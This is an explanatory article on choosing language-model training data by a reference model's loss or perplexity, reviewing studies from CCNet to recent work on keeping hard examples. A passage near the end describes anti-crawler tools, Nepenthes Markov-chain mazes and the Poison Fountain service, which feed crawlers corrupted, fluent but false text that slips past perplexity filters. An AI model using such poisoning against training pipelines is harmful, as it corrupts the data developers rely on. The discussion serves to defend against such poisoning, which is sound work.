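# Filtering training data by a reference model's loss

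## What it means to filter data by a model's loss

Loss-based filtering is a way to choose the training data for a machine-learning model. A developer first trains one model, usually a small one, on data they trust. They then run that model over a much larger and messier collection and record how well it predicts each item. They use those scores to choose the training data for a second model, which is the one they want to build. Most of the research is on language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment (a token) of a text, but researchers have also tried closely related methods on images. Researchers share this outline but disagree about most of the details, including whether to keep or discard the items that the first model predicts well.

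### Why anyone filters

Much of the raw training data for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One two-week crawl collected 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gathered everything in the archive from before 2023 and ended up with 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. Even a very large training run uses a fraction of that. The 550-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) trained on 20 trillion tokens. Quality-filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49% of the first phase of training and 38% of the second. The rest came from code, mathematics, academic papers and other sources.

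Much of what a crawler collects is also worthless as text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists boilerplate, error messages and offensive material among the usual contents. It also reports that when researchers assembled the Pile, a well-known training corpus, the most common thirteen-token sequences were runs of repeated characters, such as a string of dashes that appeared 11 million times.

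Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, give two reasons for filtering: there is too much text, and too much of it is noise. One reason can apply without the other. A developer short of computing power has to train on a subset anyway and may as well pick a good one. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, dispute that noise still does harm when computing power is plentiful. Current practice favours heavy filtering. For example, the dataset that Li and colleagues recommend keeps 3.8 trillion of their 240 trillion tokens, under 2%.

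### The procedure

The developer first chooses a seed set, a small body of trusted data that defines what counts as good, such as Wikipedia or a collection of hand-checked examples. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, the seed set is typically too small to train the final model on, so the developer uses it to guide selection from a larger, uncurated collection called the pool. In *RHO-1*, for example, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical seed set of half a billion tokens, partly hand-curated and partly written by GPT models, and used it to select from a pool of about 14 billion tokens of mathematical web pages.

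Next the developer trains a seed model on the seed set. The seed model is one kind of reference model, which is any model whose loss the developer uses to rank the pool. The reference model then scores every item in the pool. An item may be a whole document, a paragraph, a fixed-length stretch of text or, in the work of Lin and colleagues, a single token.

The developer then ranks the items by score and sets a cutoff. The fraction of the pool that is kept is the selection rate. Most filters apply the cutoff strictly, but some keep an item with a probability that depends on its score, so a few low-ranked items remain. Finally, the developer trains the target model on the remaining items.

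Albalak and colleagues describe every data selection method as a function that gives each item a score, combined with a rule that turns the score into a decision. Separating the two is useful here because two developers can compute the same score and make opposite decisions with it.

### Loss and perplexity

When a language model reads through a text, it assigns a probability at each position to every token that could come next. The loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

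loss = −(1/N) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token N)]

Each probability is conditional on all the tokens before it. If the model assigned every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so its lowest possible value is 1.

If a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 2.079. They add up to 4.852, and dividing by four gives a mean loss of 1.213 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The perplexity is e to the power 1.213, or about 3.36, which can be read as the model being as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens. The fourth token contributes 43% of the total loss, so one unlikely token can greatly change the score of a short text.

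Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give the same text a mean loss of 1.75 bits and the same perplexity, since 2 to the power 1.75 is also 3.36. Filtering by loss or by perplexity produces the same ranking, because a text with a higher loss always has a higher perplexity. The loss on a labelled image usually uses the logarithm of only one probability, the one the model gave to the correct label.

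The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) describes perplexity as a measure of a model's "surprise" at a text, and adds that we should expect lower perplexity the more similar the test text is to the training text. Perplexity therefore depends on the model as well as the text. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on code completion, builds a separate filtered training corpus for each family of models because different models give the same sample different scores.

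### Where the methods differ

Reference models range from simple n-gram models to large neural networks. An n-gram model predicts each token from the few tokens before it, using counts of how often such sequences occurred in its training text. A 5-gram model, for example, looks back four tokens. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) trained 5-gram models on Wikipedia to score web text in 48 languages, while *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used neural networks of up to 52 billion parameters. Most filters use small reference models, usually much smaller than the target model, because scoring a large corpus takes a lot of compute. Seo and colleagues put perplexity filtering of a 6-billion-token corpus with a 137-million-parameter reference model at 216 GPU-hours. At the same rate, filtering 240 trillion tokens would take roughly 8.6 million GPU-hours.

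Filters also differ in which part of the ranking they keep. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, describe three options. Low selection keeps the items with the lowest perplexity, high selection keeps those with the highest, and medium selection keeps a band around the median. At a selection rate of 50%, the medium band runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Marion and colleagues tried the same three options at rates of 10, 30, 50 and 70%. Other filters trim only the ends of the ranking. *SynthCoder*, for example, drops the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

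Most filters score the pool once, before the target model starts training. Lin and colleagues instead keep scoring while it trains. For each token in a batch, they subtract the reference model's loss from the target model's current loss, and train only on the 60 or 70% of tokens where the difference is largest. As the target model learns, its losses fall, which changes the selection. Their score is an example of a loss-difference score, which is one model's loss on an item minus another model's loss on the same item. An absolute-loss filter ranks items only by one reference model's loss.

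An alternative method, the quality classifier, ranks items without using a loss. It is a model trained to tell seed items from pool items, and its score is roughly how likely an item is to have come from the seed set. Training it requires examples from both collections, whereas a seed model needs only the seed set.

| Study | Training data of the reference model | Reference model | What the filter keeps | When it scores |
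|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzek and colleagues | Wikipedia | 5-gram model | Everything, sorted into three equal parts | Once |
| Marion and colleagues | Wikipedia, Common Crawl or larger web-scale data | 124 million to 52 billion parameters | Bottom, middle or top 10–70% | Once |
| Ankner and colleagues | Random slice of the pool | 125 million parameters | Low, medium or high part | Once |
| *SynthCoder* | Whatever the base model had trained on | The base model itself | Middle 90% | Once |
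| Lin and colleagues | Curated seed set | About 1 or 7 billion parameters | 60–70% of tokens, by loss difference | Throughout training |

Such studies are harder to compare than the table suggests because they do not all measure success in the same way. Many test the finished target model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Li and colleagues use 53 of them, from question answering to mathematics. The model's score on these tasks is its downstream accuracy. Others, including Marion and colleagues, rely mainly on the target model's perplexity on web text held back from training. The two measures can disagree because a filter changes the mix of text that the target model learns from. The model may then get worse at predicting ordinary web pages but better at answering questions, as Ankner and colleagues observed.

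### Distance from the seed, or difficulty

The reference model's training data is the most important choice, because it changes what the score means. Ankner and colleagues explain this by comparing their filter with older ones, which train an n-gram model on a curated corpus and use a new text's perplexity to estimate whether it comes from the same distribution as that corpus. Ankner and colleagues instead train their reference model on a random sample of the collection they intend to prune. That sample contains every common kind of text in about the same proportions as the full collection, so unfamiliarity no longer explains much of a high loss. The loss is then closer to a measure of difficulty, meaning how hard a text is to predict even for a model trained on similar text.

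A model trained on Wikipedia would probably give a fairly high loss to both a cookie notice and a chatty forum thread about motorcycle repair, since neither reads like an encyclopedia. A model trained on a slice of the web would give the cookie notice a very low loss, because that slice contained many near-copies of it, and would give the forum thread a middling loss. A filter that keeps low-loss items would therefore tend to discard the cookie notice under the first model and select it first under the second.

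A standard identity from information theory shows where the two meanings come from. Let q be the distribution of some type of text and p the distribution that the reference model has learned. The model's average loss on that type is

H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that comes from p differing from q. For a seed model, p is close to the distribution of the seed set, so the KL term measures how far this type of text is from the seed set. For a model trained on the pool, p is close to a mixture that includes q. If q makes up a share w of that mixture and the model has learned the mixture perfectly, the KL term is at most log(1/w) for a whole document. For a type of text that makes up a thousandth of the pool, this limit is 6.9 nats, or less than 0.007 nats per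 token in a thousand-token document, so nearly all of the score is entropy.

Real reference models are small and have not learned the pool perfectly. They fall furthest short on the long tail, the many kinds of valid example that each occur only a few times in the data, so a score meant to measure difficulty also partly measures rarity. A seed model's loss, read as a measure of resemblance to the seed data, still includes the entropy term. A page of repeated dashes looks nothing like Wikipedia, yet it can be highly predictable once the pattern is established, and Seo and colleagues cite earlier findings that repetitive noise can pass for valid text under a perplexity filter.

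Some studies use both kinds of reference model, or a kind that fits neither description. Marion and colleagues trained one small reference model on Wikipedia and another on a separate portion of Common Crawl, which makes theirs one of the few direct comparisons. Their largest reference models had been trained on far broader web data, so the loss of those models doesn't measure distance from a curated seed and doesn't quite measure difficulty relative to the pool. *SynthCoder* uses the model that is about to be trained further as the reference model, and treats a very low loss as a sign that the model has already mastered the material. A result for one of these scores is only indirect evidence about the others, and much of the published evidence comes from reference models that were never trained on a seed set.

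### Five positions

The oldest and simplest approach is to keep the text that the seed model predicts well, because a low loss indicates that the text resembles the trusted data. Others would keep text with middling or high loss, arguing that a model learns little from text it already predicts well. Others would compare two models' losses on the same item, so that text does not score badly merely for being hard to predict. Many developers instead train a classifier to distinguish the seed set from the pool. Some now argue that, with a large enough model and enough computing power, it is best to filter very little or not at all.

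## The case for keeping text the seed model predicts well

Developers keep the low-loss part of the pool because this can filter out noise without anyone having to define it in advance or collect examples of it. They usually have a trusted collection to train the seed model on, since Wikipedia alone covers hundreds of languages. A small model trained on that collection will predict ordinary prose fairly well and do badly on a string of search keywords or a page of garbled characters. The filter doesn't need to find the best text in the pool, as long as it ranks the worst text last.

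In a more ambitious version of the argument, text keeps improving all the way up the ranking, so a developer on a limited budget should train on only the top quarter. The evidence for this version is weaker than for the modest one.

### How CCNet sorts a web crawl

Current practice goes back to CCNet, the pipeline that Wenzek and colleagues built at Facebook AI. They ran it on the February 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, about 24 terabytes of text from some 3 billion pages.

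The pipeline first removes duplicated paragraphs. It lower-cases each paragraph, strips accents and punctuation, replaces numbers with a placeholder and compares short fingerprints of the results. Duplicates made up 70% of the text, and deleting them also removed many menus and cookie warnings before any model scored them. A classifier then predicts the language of each page, and the pipeline discards pages where the classifier's confidence is below 0.5.

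Next comes the seed model. For each of 48 languages, Wenzek and colleagues trained a tokenizer and a 5-gram model on that language's Wikipedia, using a technique called Kneser-Ney smoothing. Without smoothing, if a four-token context h occurred 20 times in Wikipedia and the token w followed it 5 times, the model would give w a probability of 5/20. Most five-token sequences in a new text never occurred in Wikipedia, though, and a single probability of zero would make the loss infinite. Kneser-Ney smoothing subtracts a small discount d from every count and passes the freed probability to a model with a shorter context:

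P(w | h) = max(c(h, w) − d, 0) / c(h) + λ(h) × P(w | h′)

Here c counts occurrences, h′ is h without its first token, and λ(h) is the share of probability that the discounts freed. The shorter-context models work the same way, down to single tokens, but they count how many different contexts a token has followed instead of how often it occurred. "Francisco" is common but nearly always follows "San", so it gets little probability after other words.

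Keyword spam has a high loss under a Wikipedia-trained n-gram model because few of its word sequences appear in Wikipedia. At almost every position, the model falls back on its single-token probability estimates, which are low.

Finally, the pipeline computes a perplexity for each paragraph and splits each language's documents into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail, with the lowest perplexities in the head. The cutoffs therefore differ by language.

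All this takes little compute. Processing the whole snapshot took about nine hours on 5,000 CPU cores, and the output included 532 billion tokens of English. In the main pass, the language models used 13% of the processor time, less than splitting the text into tokens (33%) or removing duplicates (40%). Neural reference models, like the one Seo and colleagues timed, need far more compute.

CCNet sorts text by perplexity but doesn't use it to delete any, so developers who discard the high-perplexity tail go further than its designers did. Wenzek and colleagues found that well-written journalism tended to land in the low-perplexity head and that keyword lists got high perplexities, but they kept the tail because it also held valid text that some applications might need.

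### Does the ranking track quality?

Wenzek and colleagues tested the ranking by training word vectors, which represent each word as a list of 300 numbers, separately on the head, middle and tail. They used the vectors to answer analogy questions of the form "man is to king as woman is to what?" In English, the vectors from the head scored 77.9, the middle 74.2 and the tail 62.0. In Polish, the scores were 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9.

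The order is the same in both languages, but in English most of the drop comes between the middle and the tail, as expected if the score mainly separates bad text from the rest. The test may also favour text resembling Wikipedia, because many of the standard questions about meaning pair countries with their capitals. But this can't fully explain the English gap between head and tail, which was 13.1 points on questions about meaning and 18.0 on questions about grammar, where encyclopedic facts don't help much.

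In their second test, they trained BERT, a language model that produces representations of whole sentences, on either the head of the crawl or Wikipedia itself. They then tested it on XNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across English, Russian, Chinese and Urdu, the models trained on the head of the crawl averaged 75.9% accuracy and those trained on Wikipedia averaged 72.6%.

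This is good evidence that a filtered crawl can replace a seed set that is too small. Urdu gained most, rising from 57.3% to 64.3%, with 2.2 gigabytes of text from the crawl compared with 106 megabytes from Wikipedia. But Wenzek and colleagues did not include an unfiltered crawl in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the filter rather than from having more text or more varied text.

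Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) compared filtered with unfiltered text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Their reference model was a 5-gram model trained on the introductions of Wikipedia articles. They used it to rank the text in C4, a web corpus that its makers had already cleaned with hand-written rules, and in OSCAR, a noisier web corpus. They then trained 2.8-billion-parameter models for 55 billion tokens and 4.2-billion-parameter models for 84 billion tokens on different parts of the ranking, repeating data where the filter left too little. The scores below are averages over 19 tasks, with 0 equivalent to guessing and 100 the maximum.

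| Pool | Target model | Unfiltered | Lowest-perplexity 25% | Lowest-perplexity 50% | Middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.8 billion | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 21.0 | 21.3 | not tested |
| C4 | 4.2 billion | 22.2 ± 1.4 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| OSCAR | 2.8 billion | 19.4 ± 0.5 | 20.1 | not tested | not tested |
| OSCAR | 4.2 billion | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 23.3 | not tested | not tested |

Every filtered model scored at least as well as its unfiltered counterpart, even though the strictest cut left only 44 billion tokens of C4 and the larger model had to train on them almost twice. Some of the gains are less certain than they look, because the ± figures are standard errors over five training runs and each filtered score comes from only one. A single run scatters about 2.2 times as widely as an average of five, so the 3.1-point gain on C4 is roughly the size of the ordinary scatter between runs. The 1.9-point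 gain on OSCAR is clearer. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend keeping filters for noisy datasets.

The table gives little support to the stronger version of the argument. On C4, the top quarter did slightly worse than the top half with the smaller model and slightly better with the larger one.

With the 25% cutoff, scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose in all four comparisons, but scores on PIQA, which tests common sense about everyday physical tasks, fell in all four. The largest PIQA fall was from 47.9 to 43.4, and two of the four were within the margin of error. A filter that favours encyclopedic prose could easily have this effect. The filtered models were also worse at predicting ordinary, unfiltered C4 text, and Ankner and colleagues observed the same divergence between loss and downstream accuracy.

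Muennighoff and colleagues also filtered OSCAR with the cleaning procedure used for ROOTS, a large multilingual corpus. This procedure combines a perplexity cutoff with six other rules, such as dropping pages with too few words or too many special characters. It left 99 billion tokens, compared with 80 billion in the lowest-perplexity quarter. The larger model scored 22.0 when trained on the ROOTS-style version and 23.3 when trained on the lowest-perplexity quarter. These were also single runs, but they suggest that a strict perplexity cutoff alone can do as well as a more elaborate set of rules.

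### Badly scanned text

The modest version of the argument fits scanned documents particularly well. When scanning software misreads a letter, it turns a familiar word into an odd sequence of fragments, and an n-gram model assigns each fragment a low probability. Detecting these spelling errors doesn't require understanding the page, so a 5-gram model can do it.

Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, used CCNet's Wikipedia models to filter out text with many scanning errors. Lucie-7B is an open French and English language model. Most of its training data is web text, but under a tenth comes from collections of old newspapers, books, theses and official documents that include many scans. For each collection, the developers chose a perplexity limit below which they saw few scanning errors, and discarded the documents above it. The limit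 was 930 for HAL, a French archive of research papers, 1500 for a collection of European Union documents, 2000 for French doctoral theses and 2310 for historical American newspapers.

The highest of these limits is about two and a half times the lowest. At a perplexity of 1,500, the filter would remove a research paper but keep a newspaper article, even if the same reference models scored both, so a developer can't take a cutoff from one collection and apply it to another. Gouvert and colleagues set their limits by inspecting documents. Their inspection is evidence that the score identifies bad scans, but it doesn't measure how much filtering improved the finished model.

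They dropped web pages with a perplexity below 10 or above 1000. The lower limit presumably guards against repetitive junk. They first applied the same limits to books and newspapers from Gallica, the digital library of the French national library. In a later version of the dataset, they replaced perplexity for these collections with a direct measure of scan quality, the scores that came with the documents, and kept documents rated at least 90 out of 100.

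### The small-loss rule for images

Researchers who train image classifiers have a similar rule, called the small-loss rule, for dealing with wrong labels rather than bad images. If the network predicts an image's label well, the label is probably right.

The best-known version is Co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) designed for data with no trusted seed set. The loss comes from the networks being trained, which learn from the same noisy labels they are supposed to filter. The apparent problem is that a large network can eventually memorise every wrong label it trains on, after which wrong labels have a low loss too.

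Keeping low-loss examples works because networks tend to fit the correct labels first. Thousands of handwritten sevens labelled "7" have features in common, so they push the network's weights in much the same direction. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, their pushes largely cancel out, and the network can fit them only by memorising one image at a time, which takes longer. So for a period early in training, mislabelled images still have a high loss.

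Co-teaching tries to make use of that period. Han and colleagues train two networks side by side. For each small batch of images, each network picks the ones on which its own loss is smallest and hands them to the other network to learn from. The fraction they keep is

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T / 10, 1)

where T is the number of passes through the data so far and τ is the share of labels that are wrong. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the networks begin with everything and narrow down to 55% over ten passes. They exchange their choices because a network that trained only on its own selection would reinforce its own mistakes.

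Han and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, after deliberately corrupting the labels. With half the labels replaced at random, an ordinary network reached 66.1% accuracy on clean test images, and Co-teaching reached 91.3%. When 45% of the images of each digit received the same wrong label, the errors no longer cancelled out, and the ordinary network fell to 56.5%, while Co-teaching reached 87.6%. With only 20% of labels wrong, Co-teaching scored 97.3%, below the 98.3% and 98.8% of two methods that model the pattern of errors directly. Selection by loss seems to be most useful when the noise is severe.

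The experimenters used small networks and simple images, and they gave the method the true error rate, which a developer with real data would have to estimate. The rule also depends on a network that is already fairly good. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) states this condition explicitly and reports more stable results from fully training both networks before using them to select examples.

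A seed model trained on correctly labelled images would meet the condition more easily. It would be reliable from the start, and it couldn't memorise the pool's wrong labels because it would never train on them. Han and colleagues did not test such a model, so their results support using one only indirectly.

### What a low loss fails to detect

A reference model's loss depends on how text is worded, and objectionable or false text can be worded conventionally. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, checked this on 5.8 million web pages from Common Crawl. They scored the pages with CCNet's method, using a model trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia, and split them into three equal groups by perplexity. They then ran four detectors for sexual content and hate speech, two that count words from a list and two trained classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT.

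| Detector | All pages flagged | Lowest-perplexity third | Highest-perplexity third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| 3 or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

Filtering by perplexity removed most of the heavily sexual pages. Hate speech was almost as common in the best third as in the worst, and slightly more common by DELIMIT's count. Perplexity correlated only weakly with any of the detectors. HateSonar flagged debates about racial supremacy and racial conspiracy theories, which people can write in complete sentences with ordinary vocabulary. The detectors are crude and often flagged different pages, so the percentages are rough. Still, a developer who wants to keep hate speech out of the training data needs a separate filter for it.

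In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) reversed the scheme by training an n-gram model on 23,702 OSCAR web pages already labeled "adult" and flagging any page the model predicted well. The ordinary classifiers they tried first did well on test data but flagged an implausible 65% to 79% of a gigabyte of OSCAR pages as harmful, while the reversed perplexity filter flagged 1%.

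The reversed filter had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed pages and false alarms) of 99% on its test set. But the harmless half of that set came from curated sources such as Wikipedia and subtitles, which are easy to tell from adult web pages. Most pages in the harmful half had a perplexity of about 4 or less, which suggests that many were near-copies of training pages. When Jansen and colleagues ran the filter on an OSCAR file from a part of the corpus that had not supplied training pages, it caught only 4 of the 31 pages already labelled as adult. They suspect that it had learned to recognise only the kinds of adult page in its training data. A filter built on good text would have the same weakness, and may recognise only the kinds of good text in its seed set.

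Formatting can also distort the score. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examines tools that website owners use against AI companies' crawlers. One of them, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages generated by a Markov chain, which picks each word according to what tended to follow the previous few, so the text makes sense for only a phrase or so. Zhang and colleagues scored the pages with DistilGPT2, a small general-purpose language model rather than a seed model. With the HTML tags left in, 68.1% of the pages generated from books passed the perplexity filter, because tags are very predictable and lowered the average. With the tags removed, the median perplexity roughly doubled and only 1.2% passed. For pages generated from web text, removing the tags reduced the pass rate from 23.4% to 1.1%.

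This supports the filter, provided that the developer extracts the text properly first. It may not fully apply to CCNet's models, however. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous few, much as a Markov chain generates it, so Markov chain text is close to the kind of nonsense that the model is worst at detecting. DistilGPT2 can use much more of the page as context.

Cleaning does not help with text that is fluent but false. Zhang and colleagues also collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers deliberately corrupted documents. They checked 158 of its texts by hand and found invented facts, broken logic or other defects in 70%. The median perplexity of its text was 31, against 42 for FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered web pages. Its text was also more predictable than FineWeb when they repeated the test with two larger models. A filter that keeps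 text such a model predicts well would rank much of this material above genuine web pages.

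## The case for keeping examples of middling or high difficulty

A developer who keeps low-loss text wants text that resembles the seed set. The argument for keeping harder examples is that the target model changes little when it trains on examples it already predicts well. Examples with a very high loss may be no more useful, because many of them are garbled or mislabeled. On this view, the most useful examples have a middling loss, or a high loss if the pool is clean.

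In most of the evidence for keeping these examples, the reference model's loss measures how difficult an example is more than how far it is from a trusted seed set. Marion and colleagues also tested a model trained on such a set and found that keeping the middle of its ranking worked best.

### Why hard examples change a model more

When a model trains on an example, it adjusts its weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on that example. The gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proved that removing an example from a training step changes the rate at which the loss on any other example falls by at most

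c × ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the size of the removed example's gradient and c is the same whichever example they remove. An example with a small gradient therefore can't have much effect at that point in training. One with a large gradient may also have little effect, because the gradients of other examples can cancel it out.

Paul and colleagues approximate the size of the gradient with the EL2N score, short for error L2-norm:

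EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that a network gives to the possible labels of image x, and y is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists. E is an average over several networks that start from different random weights.

Suppose there are three possible labels and the first is correct. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an EL2N score of 0.12 and a loss of 0.11 nats. A network that gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 has an EL2N score of 1.31, close to the maximum of 1.41, and a loss of 3.00 nats. Both measures rise as the probability of the correct label falls, but only the loss can rise without limit.

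This explains why a developer might drop the easy examples, but not why they should also drop the hardest. Li, Song and Wang (2026), in *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models*, offer a reason. If a model takes one small training step on example i, its average loss on the whole pool changes by about

−η × (ḡ · gᵢ)

where η is the size of the step, gᵢ is the example's gradient and ḡ is the average gradient over the pool. The pool's loss falls substantially only if gᵢ is large and points in roughly the same direction as ḡ. A high loss suggests that the gradient is large but gives no information about its direction. A page of random characters can change the weights a lot without helping the model predict any other page.

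The loss alone can't distinguish that page from a difficult but valuable one, such as a long mathematical proof. Cutting off the top of the ranking therefore removes some of both kinds. *SynthCoder* removes the samples with the highest perplexity anyway, on the grounds that erroneous code is more common among them.

### Training image classifiers on the hard half

Paul and colleagues tested EL2N on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained ten networks for a few passes through the data, averaged each image's scores across the networks, and trained new networks on only the highest-scoring images. Networks trained on half of the images did slightly better than networks trained on all of them. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, dropping a quarter of the images lowered accuracy by at most about 1%.

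Paul and colleagues then fixed the training set at 40% of CIFAR-10 and moved the selected band up the ranking. Accuracy rose as the band moved towards harder images, until the band included the very hardest. The best band left out roughly the top 500 images, or 1% of the dataset. Many of the highest-scoring images were unusual for their class, had odd angles or backgrounds, or were mislabelled. When the researchers randomised 10% of the labels, the best band moved down the ranking and left out more of the highest-scoring images.

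These results seem to contradict Co-teaching, probably because the labels differ in quality. Co-teaching used datasets with many deliberately corrupted labels, so a high loss usually meant a wrong label. Most CIFAR-10 labels are correct, so a high error there usually means an unusual image with the right label.

Accuracy also dropped sharply when Paul and colleagues used EL2N to keep only a very small share of the images. They suspect that a small set of very hard images leaves out whole groups of ordinary ones. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more generally that filters that rank examples by a score are unsuitable for keeping about 30% of the data or less.

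Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, repeated the experiments and confirmed most of the results. The exception was a related score computed before any training, which had seemed to work only because of a software bug. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

### How much data there is, and how clean

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked when it is right to keep the hard examples. They analysed a problem simple enough that they could calculate the answer. A "teacher", a linear classifier with a vector of N weights, T, labels each random input x with the sign of T · x. A "student", another linear classifier, has to infer the teacher's weights from P labelled examples.

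To filter the examples, Sorscher and colleagues first give a preliminary student, the probe, a small amount of training. If the probe has weights J, the margin of an example with label y (+1 or −1) is

m = J · (y x)

Examples with a large positive margin are easy because they lie well inside the correct side of the probe's boundary, while those with a small margin are hard because they lie close to it. A new student then trains on only a fraction f of the examples.

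Which examples are best to keep depends on P/N, the number of examples per weight. If P/N is small, the student does better with easy examples. These inputs are far from the boundary and line up most strongly with or against the teacher's weights, T, so the student quickly learns from their labels roughly where T points. Inputs close to the boundary are almost at right angles to T, and a student that has only a few of them tends to fit their other features. Once P/N is large, the student can find the rough direction easily, so more easy examples add almost nothing, and it needs the examples near the boundary to learn exactly where the boundary lies.

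Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained a standard image network on different amounts of CIFAR-10 and selected images by EL2N. They suggest that Paul and colleagues missed it because they always started with a large dataset.

The theory also predicts that strict filtering helps only when the ranking is accurate. If the angle between the probe's weights and the teacher's is 10 degrees and data is plentiful, keeping less than 24% of the examples brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. A seed model resembles such a probe because its training data differs from what the target model has to learn. By analogy, a narrower seed set should limit how strictly a developer can usefully filter, although Sorscher and colleagues did not test seed models.

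They also tried ten scores on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Most scores that had worked on small collections did poorly, and the best let them drop only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, possibly because the makers of ImageNet had already removed many uninformative images.

In newer theory, the case for keeping hard examples also depends on label quality. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analysed a similar linear problem in which the training labels may come from a faulty rule. In their simulations of small and large datasets with good and bad labels, keeping just the hard examples beat using all the data only when the dataset was large and the labels were good. They also proved that when data is plentiful, the labels are poor and the filter is accurate, the best subset of any given size is the easiest one.

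*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives the best policy for a linear model trained with a squared-error loss on a very large, correctly labelled dataset. The policy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples, where N is the number of weights in the model. With 1,000 examples per weight, that is 0.2% of the data. The classification error then falls in proportion to 1/P, where P is the size of the full dataset, compared with 1/√P for a model trained on everything. When data is scarce, Dohmatob found that the best policy is to keep some fraction of the easiest examples if the filter is very accurate, but that it can be best to keep everything if the filter is less accurate.

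The "hard" examples in these favourable cases are correctly labelled inputs near a decision boundary. In a web crawl, the examples with the highest loss include text that no model could learn to predict. The theory therefore gives a reason to keep harder examples as a pool gets larger and cleaner, but it doesn't support keeping the highest-loss examples in an uncleaned crawl.

### The middle of a web crawl

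Marion and colleagues tested the idea on 7.6 billion tokens from the May 2022 Common Crawl snapshot, which rule-based filters had already cleaned. They cut the text into sequences of 2,048 tokens and ranked them by perplexity. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter target model on each selection from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, for about 33 billion tokens per model.

The best filter used the largest reference model, with 52 billion parameters. Keeping the middle 50% of examples by perplexity lowered the target model's perplexity on held-out crawl text by 0.97% compared with no filtering, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Keeping the lowest-perplexity examples gave the worst results, which were even worse when a larger reference model ranked the data.

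An improvement of 1% is small, but the filtered models had to repeat their data more often. All the target models trained for equally long, so a model with half of the data went through it nearly nine times, compared with 4.4 times for the unfiltered model. A model usually learns less from text each time it is repeated.

The size of the reference model made more difference than whether the data was filtered. The best target model trained on data ranked by a 52-billion-parameter model had a perplexity 2.2% lower than the best one trained on data ranked by a 124-million-parameter model. Filtering with the large model beat no filtering by only about 1%, which implies that filtering with the small ones did slightly worse than no filtering.

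In the one direct test of a seed model, Marion and colleagues compared a reference model trained on 5.3 million tokens of Wikipedia with one trained on Common Crawl. Each had 124 million parameters. Keeping the middle 70% of the ranking worked best with both models, and selecting with the Wikipedia model led to a perplexity 0.69% lower than selecting with the Common Crawl model. The trusted seed gave a better ranking, but the best selection left out the text that the seed model predicted best. Both reference models were small, however, so neither seems to have improved on training without filtering.

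The reference model doesn't need to be fully trained. A version trained on 55% of the data worked about as well as the finished model, but one trained on 14% did not.

Marion and colleagues also applied EL2N to text, averaging the error over all the tokens. Keeping the examples with middling scores again worked best, but no version beat training on the unfiltered data. They had no more success with a memorisation score, which measures how much of a passage a model can reproduce word for word. Filtering by either score did about as well as choosing text at random.

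Finally, they tried their best filter on a target model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the model's perplexity was up to 1.5% lower than without filtering. But at this size some random subsets also beat the full dataset, so part of the improvement may not have come from the ranking.

### A small reference model and a larger target

Ankner and colleagues obtained clearer gains with a reference model of only 125 million parameters. They trained it on 26 billion tokens from the pool and used it to filter data for models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they had enough text to train these models on filtered data without repeating any.

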